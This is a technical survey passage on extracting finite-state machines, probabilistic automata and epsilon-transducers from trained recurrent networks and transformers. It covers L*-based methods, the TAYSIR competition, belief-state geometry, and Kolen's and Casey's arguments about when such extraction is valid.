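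Agreement was only 69% to 76% on four languages that require counting in cycles. Two of these are the binary numbers divisible by 3 and the binary numbers divisible by 5. The transformers had not learned these four languages, and their accuracy on them was close to 50%. The automata for languages that are difficult for transformers had around 30 states, although fewer than ten are typically enough. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformers memorise sequences. But L\* also produced a large automaton from the recurrent email network, so the size may just reflect irregular outputs.

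For parity, the automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of strings, but the recurrent network it came from agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%. If both figures are for the same strings, the automaton must disagree with the recurrent network on about half of them, so it can't be a good description of that network.

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, by Rik Adriaensen and Jaron Maene, objects that an intermediate network ties the automaton to that network's activations instead of the transformer's. Adriaensen and Maene search for counterexamples directly in the activation vector from which the transformer computes its output. For each of seven languages, they trained a small one-layer transformer three times on strings of 32 symbols and tested it on strings of 100. The transformers had to output the name of the target machine's state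 after every symbol, which makes extraction easier because the outputs alone distinguish all the states.

The method recovered the target machine in 19 of the 21 runs, but two of these successes were on parity, which the transformers had not learned. On parity, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and they were right only 46% of the time over the last ten positions of the test strings. The search presumably accepted the parity checker in those two runs because it explored only short strings. Recovering the target machine is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the language.

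In a second experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. For the language of strings made up entirely of 1s, the target machine needs a "garbage state", which it enters at the first 0 and never leaves. The training strings contained no 0s, so none of them reached this state. The transformers' accuracy at the end of the test strings was zero. The extracted machines explained this failure, because they lacked the garbage state and perfectly predicted the transformers' outputs at that position. For a language of brackets nested up to two deep, all three extractions ran out of time.

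*Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024), a workshop version, identifies another cause of failure. Sometimes a few symbols determine the state, but the transformer misidentifies them because its attention saturates.

### The TAYSIR competition

These studies trained their own networks, but the organisers of the 2023 TAYSIR competition supplied trained networks and asked for simpler models of them (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). Half of each score depended on how often the model disagreed with the network, and the rest on memory use and running time. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted a model.

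The winners, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, used L\* and a related algorithm without looking at any activations. So did the runners-up, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, who replaced equivalence queries with the random test described above, at $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$. Both teams submitted finite acceptors for the 11 networks that answer yes or no. (A second track concerned networks that output probabilities.) The table gives the number of states, where the teams published it, and the share of hidden test strings on which the acceptor and the network disagreed:

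| Network | Trained on | Winners: states | Winners: errors | Runners-up: states | Runners-up: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Elman) | regular language | 7,708 | 7.5% | 38,400 | 8.4% |
| 2 (Elman) | regular language | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 (GRU) | regular language | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 (GRU) | regular language | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 (GRU) | regular language | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 (LSTM) | regular language | 18 | 0.002% | 2 | 0.001% |
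| 7 (transformer) | regular language | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 (GRU) | enzyme data | – | 32.7% | 1 | 32.7% |
| 9 (Elman) | context-free language | – | 0.7% | 33,700 | 3.1% |
| 10 (GRU) | context-free language | – | 1.5% | 18,300 | 5.2% |
| 11 (LSTM) | enzyme data | – | 0.8% | 16,000 | 2.2% |

The error rates come from the organisers. The winners' paper gives some of them as percentages a hundred times smaller, apparently because it adds a percent sign to fractions without converting them.

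Small machines matched networks 2 to 7 almost perfectly, but this doesn't prove the machines and networks are equivalent. Muškardin and colleagues' eight-state machine made no errors on network 2, yet stronger testing led them to a ten-state machine. On network 6, the runners-up had a two-state machine that passed their random test and did slightly better than the winners' 18-state machine. Stronger testing turned up many counterexamples even to the 18-state machine, which kept growing. All these machines describe the networks well on strings like those in the hidden test, but at least some of them are wrong on other strings.

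The other networks never passed the random test used by the runners-up. For networks 1, 9, 10 and 11, Mayr and colleagues let L\* run for up to 21 hours and built machines from the unfinished tables. On network 8, longer runs made the results worse, so they submitted a machine that rejects every string. Network 1 had learned a regular language with 99.8% accuracy, but Muškardin and colleagues suspect its behaviour is not regular. Their 7,708-state machine had the lowest error, but nobody could learn much by reading it.

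The organisers also supplied a baseline that builds acceptors by clustering activation vectors. It was wrong on about half of the strings for networks 2 to 6. This comparison is biased against clustering, because Eyraud and colleagues had excluded the networks on which the baseline made no errors.

The number of queries depends on the size of the alphabet as well as the number of states. Network 7 reads 64 different symbols, and the runners-up needed 129 output queries to build its two-state machine: the empty string, the 64 strings of one symbol, and the 64 strings that add a symbol to one of those. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 100,001 queries for two states, before any testing.

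### Advice that saves queries

Fica and Otop (2025) reduce the number of queries by giving L\* rewriting rules as advice. For the quotation cell, one rule could be that replacing two consecutive letters with one never changes the last output. If L\* already has the output for a quotation mark followed by one letter, it can infer the output for a quotation mark followed by four.

The rules can also reveal errors in a conjectured machine. From any state of a correct minimal machine, both sides of a rule must lead to the same state. If they lead to different states in the conjectured machine, the algorithm constructs two strings that should have the same output but get different outputs from that machine. One of them must be a counterexample, and a single output query determines which. Fica and Otop report substantial savings in queries.

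But wrong advice can prevent L\* from finding the right machine, and with a trained network one often can't be sure the advice is true. For example, a cell that loses track of a quotation after several thousand letters breaks the rule about consecutive letters, and an algorithm that relied on the rule could miss this.

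## Transducers with probabilistic outputs

Most of the networks discussed so far gave one definite output per symbol or string. A language model instead outputs a probability distribution over the next token at each step. We write $p_u$ for the distribution that a network gives after the string $u$, and $p_u(a)$ for the probability of symbol $a$ under that distribution.

The earlier definitions still work if one treats each distribution as a single output symbol. Two histories $u$ and $v$ are then equivalent if $p_{uw} = p_{vw}$ for every continuation $w$, including the empty one. But a trained network might give a symbol a probability of 0.5012 after one history and 0.5013 after another. These histories are not equivalent, so an algorithm that relies on exact equivalence may keep adding states as long as it runs. A useful machine has to ignore small differences, but some ways of ignoring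 them don't produce a consistent machine.

### Weighted and probabilistic automata

The simplest machine with probabilistic outputs is the probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a finite set of states, a start state, a transition function, and a function that gives each state a distribution over the next symbol, including the option to end the string. A PDFA is therefore a Moore machine whose outputs are distributions, except that the start state's output now matters because it predicts the first symbol.

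The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along its path. In one of their examples, a string starts with *a* (probability 0.3) or *b* (0.7). If it starts with *a*, it then ends with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise continues with another *a*. If it starts with *b*, it then ends with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise continues with *a* or *b*. The string *aa* has probability 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072.

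People who generate text from a language model often restrict it to the few most likely options at each step. If we keep only the top two in this example, strings that start with b can never end, because a and b are both more likely than ending, so 70% of runs go on forever. A machine that describes the unrestricted model can therefore describe the restricted one very inaccurately, and vice versa.

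A weighted automaton is more general. Each transition carries a number, the weight of a path is the product of its weights, and the weight of a string is the sum over all its paths. Several transitions may leave the same state on the same symbol. For a transducer, let $T^{(y|x)}_{s \to s'}$ be the weight of reading $x$ in state $s$, writing $y$ and moving to $s'$. If these weights are probabilities that add up to 1 for each state and input, the machine is a probabilistic transducer, and

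$$\Pr(y_1 \dots y_n \mid x_1 \dots x_n) = \sum_{s_0, \dots, s_n} \Pr(s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{n} T^{(y_t|x_t)}_{s_{t-1} \to s_t}$$

The weights in linguistics need not be probabilities, as Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) note in *From monoliths to modules*.

### The ε-transducer

If outputs are random, past outputs can contain information about the machine's state that past inputs don't. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) gives the example of a channel that alternately copies and flips its input bits. Someone who starts watching partway through can't tell from the inputs alone or the outputs alone what the channel will do next. But if the last output equals the last input, the channel has just copied, so it will flip the next bit.

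Barnett and Crutchfield therefore define states as classes of joint pasts. If $h$ and $h'$ are two records of past inputs and outputs, and $\overrightarrow{X}$ and $\overrightarrow{Y}$ are the future inputs and outputs, then

$$h \sim h' \iff \Pr(\overrightarrow{Y} \mid \overrightarrow{X}, h) = \Pr(\overrightarrow{Y} \mid \overrightarrow{X}, h')$$

The classes are called causal states. Together with the two alphabets and the transition probabilities $T^{(y|x)}_{s \to s'}$, they make up the ε-transducer. (The ε here does not denote the empty string.) The current state, input and output together determine the next state, a property called unifilarity. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the ε-transducer predicts future outputs as accurately as the whole past does. Among unifilar machines that do so, it is the only one whose states have the lowest entropy. It is the probabilistic counterpart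 of the unique minimal machine in the third section.

For a language model whose full input is recorded, the joint pasts give no more information about the network than the input alone. The model's output distribution depends only on the tokens it has read, so a sample from that distribution adds no information. The causal states are then the classes of input strings defined by $p_u$.

Past outputs help when the recorded inputs leave out relevant information. For example, the three-symbol alphabet of the second section can't distinguish `'"'x` from `a"bx`. But the quotation cell's output just before the `x` is 0 in the first string and 1 in the second, so an observer who records outputs as well as inputs can tell the strings apart without a new input symbol.

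Barnett and Crutchfield measure the size of an ε-transducer by the entropy of its states, which depends on the inputs. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-step delay channel, which outputs the previous input bit and has two causal states. If the inputs are fair coin flips, both states are equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit. If the input is always 1, the channel stays in one state and the entropy is 0. By this measure, the quotation cell uses no memory on text without quotation marks, even though its table has three rows.

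### Why similar histories may not form a machine

An obvious way to ignore small differences is to merge histories whose distributions are close. The following machine reads only the symbol a:

| State | Probability of a | Probability of ending | Next state on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (start) | 0.4 | 0.6 | Q |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | R |
| R | 0.6 | 0.4 | R |

Two distributions count as similar here if no probability differs by more than 0.15. P is similar to Q, and Q to R, and both pairs stay similar after any number of further a's. But P and R differ by 0.2, so they are not similar. Because similarity isn't transitive, it doesn't sort the states into classes, and someone has to choose whether to group Q with P or with R.

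Grouping P with Q does not give a deterministic machine, because reading the symbol a leads from P to Q, inside the group, but from Q to R, outside it. Grouping Q with R makes every transition consistent and gives a machine with two states. A clustering algorithm that uses only the distances can't identify the better grouping, because Q is equally far from P and R.

*Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) raises this objection to an earlier extraction algorithm that clustered histories by similarity. Another example in the paper, the source of the table's values, shows a different problem. Suppose a network assigns probability 0.4 to the next symbol being *a* after 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, … symbols, where each gap is one longer than the last, and 0.6 at all other times. A one-state machine that always assigns 0.5 is never off by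 more than 0.1.

Yet a method that merges only histories with similar futures would need infinitely many states here. For example, after two more symbols, histories of length 2 and 4 have lengths 4 and 6, and the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, which are not similar. The same argument applies to any two lengths on the list. So a good finite approximation can exist even though the method would never find one.

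### Equivalence classes of distributions

Carrasco and colleagues instead sort the distributions into classes before comparing histories. One of their rules is quantisation: divide the range from 0 to 1 into $\kappa$ equal intervals, and count two distributions as equal if, for each symbol, both probabilities fall in the same interval. Write $=_E$ for this relation. Two histories are then equivalent if

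$$p_{uw} =_E p_{vw} \quad \text{for every continuation } w$$

This relation is transitive and still holds after the same symbol is added to both histories, so it is a congruence. Each class has exactly one successor for each symbol, for the same reason as in the deterministic case. If there are finitely many classes, a version of L\* finds the machine. If there are infinitely many, no finite machine matches the network up to $=_E$, so the mismatch in the example with growing gaps can't arise.

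For the three distributions above, the result depends heavily on $\kappa$:

| Distribution (a, end) | Intervals with κ = 2 | Intervals with κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | lower, upper | middle, middle |
| 0.5, 0.5 | upper, upper | middle, middle |
| 0.6, 0.4 | upper, lower | middle, middle |

The machine keeps all three states with $\kappa = 2$ and has only one with $\kappa = 3$, so neither setting produces the two-state machine. The network with growing gaps needs infinitely many states with $\kappa = 2$ and one with $\kappa = 3$.

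The congruence removes the arbitrary choice of clusters, but the interval boundaries are still arbitrary. With $\kappa = 2$, probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 count as different, while 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same. More intervals reduce the largest possible absolute error, $1/\kappa$, but the relative error can still be large. With $\kappa = 100$, probabilities of 0.001 and 0.008 still share an interval. If four symbols in a string have this error, the string's total probability is wrong by a factor of $8^4 = 4{,}096$.

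Depending on the research question, two distributions can also count as equal if they have the same $r$ most likely symbols, the same ranking of those symbols, or the same set of possible symbols. For example, a researcher who only cares which token GPT-2 ranks first can ignore the probabilities.

### Extraction from constrained language models

L\* takes a lot of computation on a language model because the vocabulary is large. In *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*, Carrasco and colleagues avoid this by studying the language model together with a guide, a small automaton that specifies which symbols may come next. A symbol can stand for a whole phrase, such as "was trained in". At each step, the guide gives weight 1 to permitted symbols and 0 to the rest. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a new language model over the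 guide's small alphabet.

Many strings now have probability zero. The ordinary congruence separates two histories even if they differ only after a continuation that can't occur. Carrasco and colleagues compare histories only after continuations that are possible for both, which can merge more states. Their algorithm, Omit-Zero, also never queries an impossible string.

The timing tests used random automata with up to 1,000 states, in which each symbol had about a 90% chance of being impossible. At the largest size, Omit-Zero was about 24 times as fast as the standard algorithm and about three times as fast as a version that recognised impossible strings but still queried them.

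They then used it on GPT-2 to look for bias in how the model continues "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in". The guide allowed ten fields, including medicine, art and engineering, and sampling kept only the two most likely symbols. The probabilities in the extracted machine varied considerably with a setting of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With one setting, "medicine" is a single token that begins with a space, while with the other it is split into "med", "ic" and "ine", and its probability is the product of three probabilities. Any apparent bias in the table could therefore come partly from the tokenizer.

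### Beliefs about a hidden state

Rounding deals with small irregularities, but a perfect predictor may need infinitely many states even if a tiny machine produces the data. The predictor receives only the symbols, not the machine's current state, so it has to track how likely each state is.

Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a simple example. A source with three hidden states emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Call the states Zero, One and Random after what they emit next. The predictor's belief state is a probability distribution over these three, given the symbols so far. After a symbol $y$, Bayes' rule updates a belief $b$ to

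$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\, T^{(y)}_{s \to s'}}{\sum_{s, s''} b(s)\, T^{(y)}_{s \to s''}}$$

where $T^{(y)}_{s \to s'}$ is the probability that the source emits $y$ and moves from $s$ to $s'$. If all three states are equally likely at the start, this leads to seven beliefs:

| Shortest history | Zero | One | Random | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
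| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The source has three states, but the minimal predictor has seven, each a belief about which state the source is in. Three of these beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol, but they can't be merged because they lead to different probabilities for the symbol after it. If the next symbol is 0, the probability of another 0 is 1/3 after the empty history, 0 after the history 10, and 1 after the history 01.

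In this source, at most three symbols reveal the hidden state. It stays known after that because the current state and symbol determine the next state. With noise, a predictor may never be certain of the state. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that stores one hidden bit, a transducer that reads actions and writes observations. The action "reset" replaces the bit with a fair coin flip and "hold" keeps it. After either action, the environment outputs a noisy reading of the bit.

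Suppose the reading is wrong 10% of the time. Each reading of 1 then multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 9, and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. If every reading since the reset is 1, the odds go from 9 to 81 to 729, and the probability that another hold gives a reading of 1 goes from 0.820 to 0.890 to 0.899. Each additional 1 produces a different belief, so the ε-transducer has infinitely many states, although the environment has only two.

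Quantisation doesn't help, even though the numbers soon become almost identical. The belief depends on how many more 1s than 0s the predictor has read since the reset. After three 0s, a lead of three is gone and the prediction returns to 0.5, but a lead of ten is still seven and the prediction stays near 0.9. The predictor therefore has to keep an unlimited count, like the bracket checker.

The number of states also depends on which inputs occur. Baltieri and colleagues connect the environment to a controller that holds once or twice after each reset. Each hidden bit then produces at most three readings, so the lead stays between −3 and 3, and a finite machine predicts the combined system exactly. A small machine extracted from a network exposed only to inputs from such a controller may fail when the input holds more than twice between resets.

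### Belief geometry in a transformer

Shai and colleagues tested whether a trained transformer tracks beliefs of this kind. They used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Any belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, the beliefs of a perfect predictor form an infinite fractal inside the triangle. They also claim in their post that a predictor's beliefs always settle into a set that matches the generator's states. This is true of the source with seven beliefs but not of Mess3, where the same token can lead from one hidden state to several others, so even a belief that starts out certain becomes uncertain.

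They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token. At each position, they recorded the 64 numbers in its residual stream (the vector that every layer reads and adds to) after the last layer. They calculated the correct belief for the same position with Bayes' rule, then fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities. The regression found a plane in which the activation vectors formed a pattern very similar to the predicted fractal.

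A regression with 64 inputs could produce a pattern by chance, so they shuffled which belief belonged to which history and fitted the regression again. The new fit mapped every activation vector to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also missing early in training and became sharper as training went on.

In other experiments, the last layer didn't contain the whole geometry, which was spread over earlier layers. Shai and colleagues suggest that, just before the output, the network can drop the difference between beliefs with the same next-token probabilities because it no longer needs it. A search of the last layer alone could therefore miss states that the network distinguishes in earlier layers.

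All their sources were small, and they tested how the beliefs were arranged but not whether the network updates from one belief to the next as the formula requires. A regression also can't show that the network uses the beliefs it contains. Boyd and colleagues cite two follow-ups as further evidence that networks reconstruct such states: *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) and *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026).

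A finite generator of the data therefore doesn't imply a finite predictor inside the network. A table for a perfect predictor of Mess3 would need a row for every point of the fractal. A real transformer has limited context and precision, so it has finitely many distinct beliefs, but their number grows with the length of the context. If an extraction method returns a ten-state machine from such a network, it has done so by discretising the beliefs, and some of the machine's states group together histories that give different probabilities for future tokens.

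### Building large ε-transducers from small ones

Even a finite machine may be too large to read if it describes several things at once. Boyd and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, one can instead describe each part separately without losing minimality. Suppose a transducer $T$ reads $X$ and writes $Y$, and a transducer $U$ reads both $X$ and $Y$ and writes $Z$. As with Mealy machines, a state of the composite is a pair $(r, s)$. Its transition probabilities are products:

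$$V^{(yz|x)}_{rs \to r's'} = T^{(y|x)}_{r \to r'}\; U^{(z|xy)}_{s \to s'}$$

The theorem is that the composite of two ε-transducers $T$ and $U$ is also an ε-transducer. If two histories lead to the same pair of states, they give the same predictions for $Y$ and for $Z$ given $Y$. Multiplying these probabilities gives the same predictions for $Y$ and $Z$ together. Conversely, if two histories give the same predictions for $Y$ and $Z$ together, summing over $Z$ gives equal predictions for $Y$, so $r$ is the same for both histories. Dividing the joint probabilities by those for $Y$ then gives equal predictions for $Z$ given $Y$, so $s$ is also the same.

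The result requires that information flows only from $T$ to $U$, that no output depends on later inputs, and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. The intermediate output $Y$ must also stay visible. For example, if a parity checker feeds a component that always outputs 0, the pair needs two states when the parity is visible, but only one when just the final output is visible.

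The division in the proof also requires the probability of $Y$ to be above zero. This matters for neural networks because a layer's output is usually a fixed function of its input, so every other output has probability zero. Suppose $T$ copies its input bit, and $U$ outputs 1 only if $x$ and $y$ differ after an odd number of 1s. $U$ alone needs two states to track the parity, but when it follows $T$, one state is enough because $x$ and $y$ never differ and $U$ always outputs 0. The theorem holds here only if we define $U$ on just the inputs that $T$ can send.

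If the conditions hold, the separate tables take up much less space than a single combined table, because their sizes add instead of multiplying. A predictor can likewise keep one small belief per component instead of one belief about all the components together.

To find the components, Boyd and colleagues define a measure that is zero exactly when one set of variables could be the output of a transducer driven by the others. Their algorithm repeatedly removes the smallest such set. The decomposition it finds may depend on how it breaks ties, and it requires probabilities over long histories, which can be infeasible to compute. They have not yet tried it on a trained network.

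## Finite machines and continuous activations

As the Mess3 example showed, an extraction method can produce a finite machine from a network that doesn't work like one. In the early 1990s, soon after the first extraction experiments, John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that this could result from the network's own dynamics or from the researcher's choice of what to measure.

### Kolen's objection

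The argument from dynamics is that extraction methods group activation vectors by distance, while a state is a class of histories with the same future. This grouping works if nearby vectors have the same future, but in some systems they don't.

A rule is sensitive to initial conditions when small differences between starting values grow large. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. After four steps, 0.10 has become 0.60 and 0.11 has become 0.76. The gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.16, and it keeps doubling until it is about as wide as the range allows.

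Kolen gave an example of a network with three recurrent units and no input, which outputs A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 vectors within 0.01 of a common centre. After seven steps, the vectors lay on both sides of the output boundary for the first time, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. Dividing the vectors into smaller classes only delays this. Eventually the vectors in one class lead to different classes, so the extracted machine looks nondeterministic although the network is deterministic. Kolen added that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

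This shows that a recurrent network can behave this way, but doesn't establish how trained networks usually behave. Training can also discourage this behavior, as the spectral-norm penalty used by Ginn and colleagues does.

In the argument from measurement, a point moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes r if it is on the right half and l if it is on the left. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and at any given speed the run lengths differ by at most one. Kolen collected the possible pairs of runs for all speeds into one language. No finite automaton recognises it, because checking a run of l's requires knowing how long the run of r's was. It is context-free, like the language of balanced brackets. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the language becomes context-sensitive, a more complex class.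 The motion is the same in both cases, so Kolen concluded that the complexity came from the observer.

The language in this example combines many points with different speeds, and a single point produces at most three different pairs of runs. The example therefore doesn't show that a different measurement can change the complexity of one particular system, but a recurrent network with a single unit does.

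### A one-unit network with and without a finite machine

Let the network read 0s and 1s, start at $h_0 = 0$, and average its activation with each new symbol:

$$h_t = \frac{h_{t-1} + x_t}{2}$$

It outputs 1 if $h_t > \theta$ and 0 otherwise. In binary, $h_t$ is the input in reverse, with the latest symbol right after the point. After 110, for example, $h$ is 0.011 in binary, or 0.375.

With $\theta = 1/3$, a Moore machine with three states gives exactly the same outputs:

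| State | Range of h | Output | Next on 0 | Next on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (start) | 0 to 1/3 | 0 | Low | Middle |
| Middle | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1 | Low | High |
| High | 2/3 to 1 | 1 | Middle | High |

Reading 0 halves $h$, so it takes the High range to values between 1/3 and 1/2, which are all in Middle. The other five transitions can be checked the same way. The activation never equals 1/3 or 2/3, because it is always a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2.

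The cuts for any threshold $\theta$ can be found from the values of $h$ at which the next output changes. If the next symbol is 0, the output is 1 when $h > 2\theta$. If the next symbol is 1, the output is 1 when $h > 2\theta - 1$. One of these two bounds lies between 0 and 1, and the machine needs a cut there. Repeating this with each new cut gives the next one, which is the fractional part of twice the previous cut. Starting from 1/3, this gives 2/3 and then 1/3 again, so the procedure stops.

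For a fraction $p/q$, every cut is a fraction with denominator $q$, so there are only finitely many. For an irrational $\theta$, the cuts never repeat. If they did, $2^m\theta$ and $2^n\theta$ would differ by a whole number for some $m \neq n$, and $\theta$ would be a fraction. For any two cuts, some history puts $h$ between them, so there are infinitely many classes of histories and no finite machine is exact. Changing only the measurement therefore changes this network's behaviour from regular to non-regular. The network isn't sensitive to initial conditions, since every step halves the distance between two activations.

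An approximate machine is easy to build, however. A machine that stores the last $k$ symbols can compute the first $k$ binary digits of $h$. These determine the output unless they are also the first $k$ digits of $\theta$, in which case the machine outputs 0. On uniformly random inputs, this happens with probability $2^{-k}$, so the machine is wrong on at most that fraction of inputs. It also needs far fewer than $2^k$ states, because it behaves like the same network with a threshold that has only $k$ binary digits. Doubling such a number $k$ times leaves no fractional part, so there are at most $k$ cuts and at most $k + 1$ states. With $k = 20$, a machine with at most 21 states is wrong on less than one in a million random inputs, though it may be wrong much more often on inputs chosen to end in the 20 ambiguous symbols.

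Exact machines of very different sizes can behave almost identically. Changing $\theta$ from $1/3$ to $0.3333$ increases the number of states from three to 505, because the doubling then produces 504 different cuts. But the two machines' outputs differ on only about one long random string in 30,000.

The network also shows how clustering can produce the kind of illusion that Kolen described. On long random inputs, $h$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so k-means with three clusters would put its boundaries close to 1/3 and 2/3. The transitions in the table don't depend on $\theta$, so they would look almost perfectly deterministic for any threshold. If $\theta$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.707), a majority vote assigns output 1 to High and output 0 to the other two clusters. The extracted three-state machine is then right on 96% of random strings, even though no finite machine matches the network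 exactly.

### Networks that tolerate small disturbances

Mike Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave conditions under which extraction finds an automaton that the network actually implements. His theorem covers networks that perform a finite-state computation robustly, meaning that slight noise in their activations doesn't disrupt it. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* summarises the theorem as requiring a separate closed region of activation vectors for each state of the automaton. Each region must have an interior, so it can't be just a point or a line, and each input symbol takes every vector in a region into the region of the next state. Blair and Pollack (1995) conclude in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* that the grid method of Giles and colleagues will therefore recover the automaton if the grid is fine enough.

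Casey also claimed a corollary in the other direction, that a recurrent network that computes reliably despite noise can only do what a finite machine does. Suppose a network has one unit with a value between 0 and 1, noise can move that value by any amount up to 0.01 at each step, and the network's answers must always be right. If some continuation should be accepted after one history and rejected after another, the values that noise can produce after the two histories must not overlap, because from a shared value the network would have to both accept and reject that continuation. The two values before noise must therefore be more than 0.02 apart, which leaves room for at most 50 classes of non-empty histories. With 100 units, the same count allows up to $50^{100}$ classes, or about $10^{170}$, so a machine that is guaranteed to be finite may still be too large to read.

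Casey's published proof wrongly assumed that a bounded region can hold only finitely many separate sets with an interior, as Maass and Orponen pointed out in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are a counterexample. Casey accepted that the proof was technically incorrect and published *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. In the argument above, the fixed amount of noise rules out intervals that keep shrinking.

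Robustness is a strong requirement. The smooth parity network from the fourth section meets it because $u - v$ stays near 0.1 or 0.9, and disturbances of up to 0.01 in each unit never push it across the gap. The averaging network with $\theta = 1/3$ matches its three-state machine on every string but isn't robust, because its activations come arbitrarily close to 1/3 from both sides and any noise causes errors. A fine grid doesn't help much here. Three equal intervals give the exact machine, but with 1,024, the interval that contains 1/3 includes vectors with both outputs.

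Blair and Pollack used this idea to test whether a trained network's behaviour is regular. They first divided the activation vectors into those the network accepts and those it rejects, then applied partition refinement until the machine was deterministic. The doubling of $\theta$ above is an example of this procedure. If the network's behaviour isn't regular, the splitting never ends in theory, but on a computer it must end because the grid has finitely many points. Blair and Pollack therefore compared the sizes of the machines they obtained on two grids. Similar sizes suggest that the behaviour is regular, and rapid growth suggests that it isn't.

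They trained networks with two recurrent units on the small sets of example strings that Tomita had published for his seven languages:

| Training set | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Tomita's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, after 200 passes | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 passes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
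| 6, after 200 passes | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after 600 passes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Every network had learned its training strings, but networks 2, 3 and 7 still appeared non-regular after 10,000 passes. Network 4 became regular between passes 371 and 372, when its weights moved by a total distance of only 0.004. On the finer grid, the largest machine shrank from 2,564 states to four. Network 5 had no visible clusters, but the procedure still found a seven-state machine, so separate clusters aren't necessary for regular behaviour.

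These results strongly support Kolen's concern, but the training sets were tiny and consistent with many languages. Blair and Pollack suggest that more comprehensive training sets might prevent non-regular solutions. Merrill and Tsilivis trained larger networks and recovered the correct automaton for most of the same languages.

### What noise does to computational power

Casey required the output to be right every time, which is impossible with many realistic kinds of noise. Gaussian noise, for example, has a small chance of moving an activation arbitrarily far. Maass and Orponen therefore required only that the network accept strings in the language with probability at least $1/2 + \rho$, and other strings with probability at most $1/2 - \rho$, for some fixed $\rho > 0$.

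Maass and Orponen assume that the activation vectors stay in a bounded region and that noise moves each vector according to a probability density that changes smoothly, except possibly between a finite number of separate parts of the region. Under these assumptions, the network can recognise only regular languages, however small the noise and however long the computation. Without noise and with unlimited precision, recurrent networks can simulate any computer program. Maass and Orponen also prove that for every regular language over two symbols, some recurrent network recognises it without error if the noise stays below a certain size. In *On probabilistic analog automata*, Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann (2003) later proved that a more general kind of automaton can also recognise only regular languages, under very mild conditions.

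If the noise can move a vector far, even with tiny probability, the limit is much stricter. Maass and Sontag prove in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise can recognise a language only if there is some number $r$ such that, for every string of at least $r$ symbols, the last $r$ symbols determine whether the string is in the language. Such a network can't recognise the language of strings that begin with 0, or parity, which depends on every symbol.

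The proof shows that with such noise, every step has at least a constant probability $c > 0$ of replacing the current vector with one drawn from a fixed distribution, unrelated to the past. After $r$ steps, a difference in history can therefore change the probability of acceptance by at most $(1-c)^r$. To separate a string in the language from one outside it, the probabilities must differ by at least $2\rho$. If $c = 0.001$ and the network must be right 90% of the time, the difference has to be at least 0.8, so nothing that happened 224 or more symbols ago can affect the answer.

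The approximate machine for the averaging network tolerates this noise because it stores only the last $k$ symbols, but the quotation cell's machine does not, since a quotation can be any length and no fixed $k$ is enough.

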